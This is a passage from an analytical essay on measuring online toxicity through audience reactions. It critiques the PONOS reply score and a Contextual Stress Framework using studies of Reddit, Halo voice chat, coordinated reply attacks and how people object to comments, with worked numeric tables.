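Efstratiou (2024), in *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards*, found a milder penalty in four political communities on Reddit. Some members also took part in r/changemyview, a forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions. Their comments were less hostile than those of similar members who did not take part, but their comments in the political communities scored 2.5% to 19.2% lower in upvotes minus downvotes. The effects were small, and the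 comments were also harder to read, which may explain part of the difference.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which only the speaker's voice differed. Kuznekoff and Rose played 245 matches of the video game Halo 3, and in some of them broadcast harmless recorded phrases, such as "I like this map", in a man's or a woman's voice. According to the abstract in Game Developer's *Reactions to a woman's voice in an FPS game*, the woman's voice received three times as many negative comments as the man's voice or no voice. PsyPost's *Female Halo 3 gamers receive three times as many negative comments* reports that players sometimes answered "hi" or "good game" with sexual insults. Kasumovic and Kuznekoff (2015), in *Insights into Sexism*, reanalysed the recordings and found that players who were doing badly were especially hostile to the woman. The share of negative replies to these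 phrases would therefore have measured the listeners' prejudice and frustration.

Berezin and colleagues respond that PONOS measures social tension, so a high score should prompt a person to look at the discussion rather than trigger removal. This protects the speaker from an automatic penalty, but it also means accepting that the score can't show who is at fault.

### Applause for hate

In 2017, r/The_Donald was a large Reddit community of Donald Trump's supporters. GNET (2020), a research network on extremism and technology, describes a comparison of the community's most upvoted comments with 1,000 random ones. Members most often upvoted extreme views about Muslims and the political left. If the replies were as approving as the votes, these comments would have had a low PONOS.

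Approval of harsh words isn't always a bad sign. On r/RoastMe, people post photos of themselves and ask strangers to insult them. Shankaran and Sharma found that their classifier's toxicity scores followed much the same pattern there as in other communities. PONOS could be low on both r/RoastMe and r/The_Donald, even though only the targets on r/RoastMe had agreed to the insults.

The best reply is that most communities don't reward toxicity. Across 100 Reddit communities, *The Language of Approval* (2025) found that more toxic posts were slightly less likely to reach the top quarter of scores, with an odds ratio of 0.95. The tendency is weak, since it would lower a 25% chance only to about 24%. The result is also an average, so a few of the communities could still reward abuse.

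Hostile posts can also win approval outside fringe forums. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (Markowitz and Taylor, 2025) cites a study of more than 1.2 million tweets by American politicians, in which uncivil tweets got more likes than civil ones. The paper's own data come from Parler, a lightly moderated network where users could upvote posts but not downvote them. When a user's hateful posts got more upvotes than usual, the user's next post was slightly less likely to be hateful, but their posts over the following week contained slightly more hate. Approval may therefore sometimes encourage behaviour that looks harmless because its PONOS is low.

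### Targets who leave or never see the post

A post can make the person it mocks leave and still have a PONOS of zero, if the only people who reply are the author's friends. Researchers can check activity records to see whether the person left, or ask them, but only if they know whom the post was about.

Some targets never see or understand the post. Berezin and colleagues rate an obscene message in Chinese as low in toxicity when the recipient can't read Chinese, because the recipient feels no stress. They add that it would be toxic if it reached people who understood it. Their reasoning is consistent, but it is harder to accept for a post that publishes a woman's address and urges readers to visit her. She may be in danger even if the post causes her no stress. A defender of the measure can say that such a post is dangerous instead of toxic, and that platforms need a separate rule against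 it.

### Organised replies

An organised group can raise or lower a post's PONOS. Suppose a journalist's article has 40 genuine replies, 10 of them negative, so its PONOS is 0.25. Adding 60 hostile replies from fake accounts would raise it to 0.70, while adding 60 replies of praise instead would lower it to 0.10.

Serrato and Schafer (2020), in *Reply All*, documented coordinated replying in a Twitter network that supported the Chinese Communist Party. Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, trained programs to detect the tweets under attack and the accounts attacking them. According to their summary, the main targets were journalists, news media, officials and politicians.

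Detection is the best defence against flooding, and it works fairly well. The program for finding attackers would rank a random attacking account above a random ordinary one 97% of the time. The program for finding attacked tweets would rank a random attacked tweet above a random ordinary one 88% of the time. In the example, removing 54 of the 60 hostile fake replies and no genuine ones would lower PONOS from 0.70 to 0.35. But Pote and colleagues used data on known influence operations, and new campaigns may behave differently. Some floods also consist of real people who are genuinely angry because an influencer told them to be, and removing fake accounts would leave their replies in the count.

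### What people write when they object

Negative replies would be better evidence of toxicity if they showed what people objected to. *Beyond ad hominem attacks* (Shea, Omapang and colleagues, 2025), a Cornell University study, examined replies to other people's comments on American news videos. It defined an objection as an attempt to stop someone from saying such things, which is narrower than disagreement. Only 8.7% of 6,500 replies in one sample and 7.8% of 2,004 in another were objections. The table shows how people objected.

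| Type of objection | 566 objections, YouTube and Twitter, 2021 | 157 objections, CNN on YouTube, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking the person ("racist") | 42% | 45% |
| Arguing that the comment is false or illogical | 23% | 17% |
| Dismissing the comment with a label ("fake news") | 12% | 11% |
| Calling the comment morally wrong | 8% | 20% |
| Telling the person to leave | 7% | 6% |
| Announcing one's own departure | 5% | 1% |
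| Threatening violence | 3% | 1% |

The most common objection was itself an insult, so a toxicity classifier scoring these discussions might rate the people defending a norm as more toxic than the person who broke it. Calling someone "racist" identifies the supposed offence in a way that calling them an "idiot" doesn't. Many other objections were about whether something was true, which is consistent with the anger that follows community notes.

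Only 27 of the 8,504 replies said the writer was leaving. This may be an undercount, because each objection was counted under one type, so an insult followed by a goodbye may have been counted only as an insult. Even so, replies are a poor record of who leaves.

The coders judged only the replies, not the comments they answered, so the results can't show how often the objections were deserved. Even so, counting objections would come closer to measuring broken norms than counting every negative reply, though it would take more work. Shea and colleagues recruited 371 crowd workers and taught each to recognise one type, but only 63% passed the quiz afterwards.

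### The Contextual Stress Framework

In the current version of their paper, Berezin and colleagues answer some of these objections with a theory called the Contextual Stress Framework. It treats toxicity as a property of an event, not of a text. The event is

e<sub>a</sub> = (x, C, a),

where x is the act, such as a post, C is its context and a is an audience. A joke about death is one event among doctors and another at a funeral, even if the words are the same.

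Each event gets two ratings from 0 to 1. The first, ν (nu), is how far the audience perceives a broken norm. The other, σ (sigma), is how much stress the audience feels because of it. A function g combines them:

toxicity for audience a = g(ν, σ).

The function has to return zero if either rating is zero. An average doesn't work because it would give the hospital's announcement (ν = 0, σ = 0.9) a score of 0.45. Multiplying the ratings or taking the smaller one gives zero, and Berezin and colleagues allow either method.

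Stress counts toward toxicity only if it comes from the broken norm. Suppose a doctor delivers a terrible diagnosis a little brusquely, so that ν is 0.3 and the patient's total stress is 0.9. If the brusqueness caused a stress of only 0.2, the toxicity is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, rather than the 0.27 that the total stress would give. To estimate the stress caused by the brusqueness, researchers would have to compare the patient's reaction with reactions to the same diagnosis delivered kindly.

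The choice between the product and the minimum can reverse a ranking:

| Event | ν | σ | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A is more toxic by the product, and B is more toxic by the minimum. Taking the minimum also assumes that 0.5 on the norm scale is equal to 0.5 on the stress scale, and it isn't clear what that would mean. So two studies could both follow the framework and produce scores that can't be compared.

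A further step summarises the results for several audiences as a weighted sum:

T = Σ w<sub>a</sub> × g(ν<sub>a</sub>, σ<sub>a</sub>),

where w<sub>a</sub> is the weight of audience a. The result for one audience is a finding about that audience, whereas T also depends on whose reactions the researcher considers important.

Whether to remove a post is also a separate question from how people react to it. A platform might keep satire that upsets many people and delete a threat that hardly anyone saw. Berezin and colleagues mention the United Nations' Rabat Plan of Action, which lists six factors for assessing incitement: context, speaker, intent, content, extent and likelihood of harm. The speaker's intent, for example, doesn't depend on how anyone reacted.

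### What remains for text classifiers

Under the framework, a text classifier can estimate ν as long as its user states the assumed context. A Perspective score of 0.85 might indicate to what extent Jigsaw's raters would see a broken norm if they read the comment on its own. Anyone who applies the score to r/BlackPeopleTwitter would have to show that its members see the same broken norms.

The Perspective score can't measure the stress, σ. If ν is 0.85, the toxicity can be anything from 0 to 0.85, depending on σ. The score is also an imperfect estimate of ν, because Perspective's raters were judging in part whether a comment would make people leave, which is closer to a guess about σ.

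### The cases again

The next table applies the framework to the earlier cases.

| Case | Result | Is the objection settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital closure | Stress but no broken norm, so zero | Yes, if researchers can separate the causes of stress |
| Falsehood exposed by a note | Both ratings may rise | No, a polite falsehood can count as toxic |
| "I like this map" in a woman's voice | High for some players, zero for others | No, someone must choose the audience |
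| Hate that a forum applauds | Low for the forum, high for targets who read it | Yes, if the targets count |
| Insults on r/RoastMe | No broken norm, so zero | Yes |
| Target who leaves in silence | High for the target | In theory, but replies won't show it |
| Target who never sees the post | Zero for the target | Only if other rules cover the danger |
| Fake replies | No evidence of real stress | In theory, but someone has to detect them |

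The framework is most convincing on bad news, which can upset people without breaking a norm and so doesn't count as toxic. It helps least when people object to the speaker. If a player sincerely believes that women don't belong in the game and is upset to hear a woman speak, both ratings are high, and even a friendly remark from her is toxic for that player. Berezin and colleagues define toxicity by "accepted" morality, but this doesn't exclude the prejudice where most players share it, because it is then the accepted norm.

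### Whose reaction should count?

The framework allows extra weight for targets' reactions because targets bear the harm and often recognise an insult that others miss. Berezin and colleagues describe a flirtatious joke that the speaker considers a compliment and the recipient experiences as a violation. Many workplaces would side with the recipient.

But a corrupt official is also the target of the article that exposes them, and may be offended and distressed. One way to prevent such people from vetoing criticism is to give extra weight only to the reactions of people attacked for who they are. Meta's rules on hateful conduct, for example, cover attacks on people for protected characteristics but not attacks on ideas or institutions. This weighting would leave out someone bullied for their clothes or their stammer, unless the list of protected characteristics were long.

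A community's members know its jokes and dialect and have to live with its rules, so they are the natural judges of toxicity when the people affected belong to the community and can object safely, as on r/RoastMe. The case for relying on members' judgment is much weaker on r/The_Donald, where Muslims were mostly talked about rather than taking part.

Having the same cross-section of the public judge every forum makes forums easier to compare and prevents a hateful group from approving its own posts. However, outsiders may misread a dialect or a reclaimed slur, and they bring their own prejudices. The University of Glasgow's *Women football commentators judged more harshly than men* reports that listeners gave women lower ratings than men for identical commentary. A cross-section can also leave out the people with the most at stake. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample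 of 100 people has a 37% chance of including none of its members.

The choice can decide which of two posts is more toxic. Suppose a political forum has a hateful joke about Muslims that its regulars enjoy, and a polite criticism of the regulars' favourite politician. Multiplying invented ratings gives these results:

| Audience | Joke: ν × σ | Criticism: ν × σ |
|---|---|---|
| People the post is about | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
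| Regulars | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Cross-section of the public | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |

If the three audiences get equal weight, T is 0.34 for the joke and 0.18 for the criticism. If the regulars get 90% of the weight and the other two audiences get 5% each, T is 0.06 for the joke and 0.43 for the criticism. PONOS comes close to the second weighting because regulars write most of the replies. If a study publishes the result for each audience, readers who disagree with its weights can apply their own.
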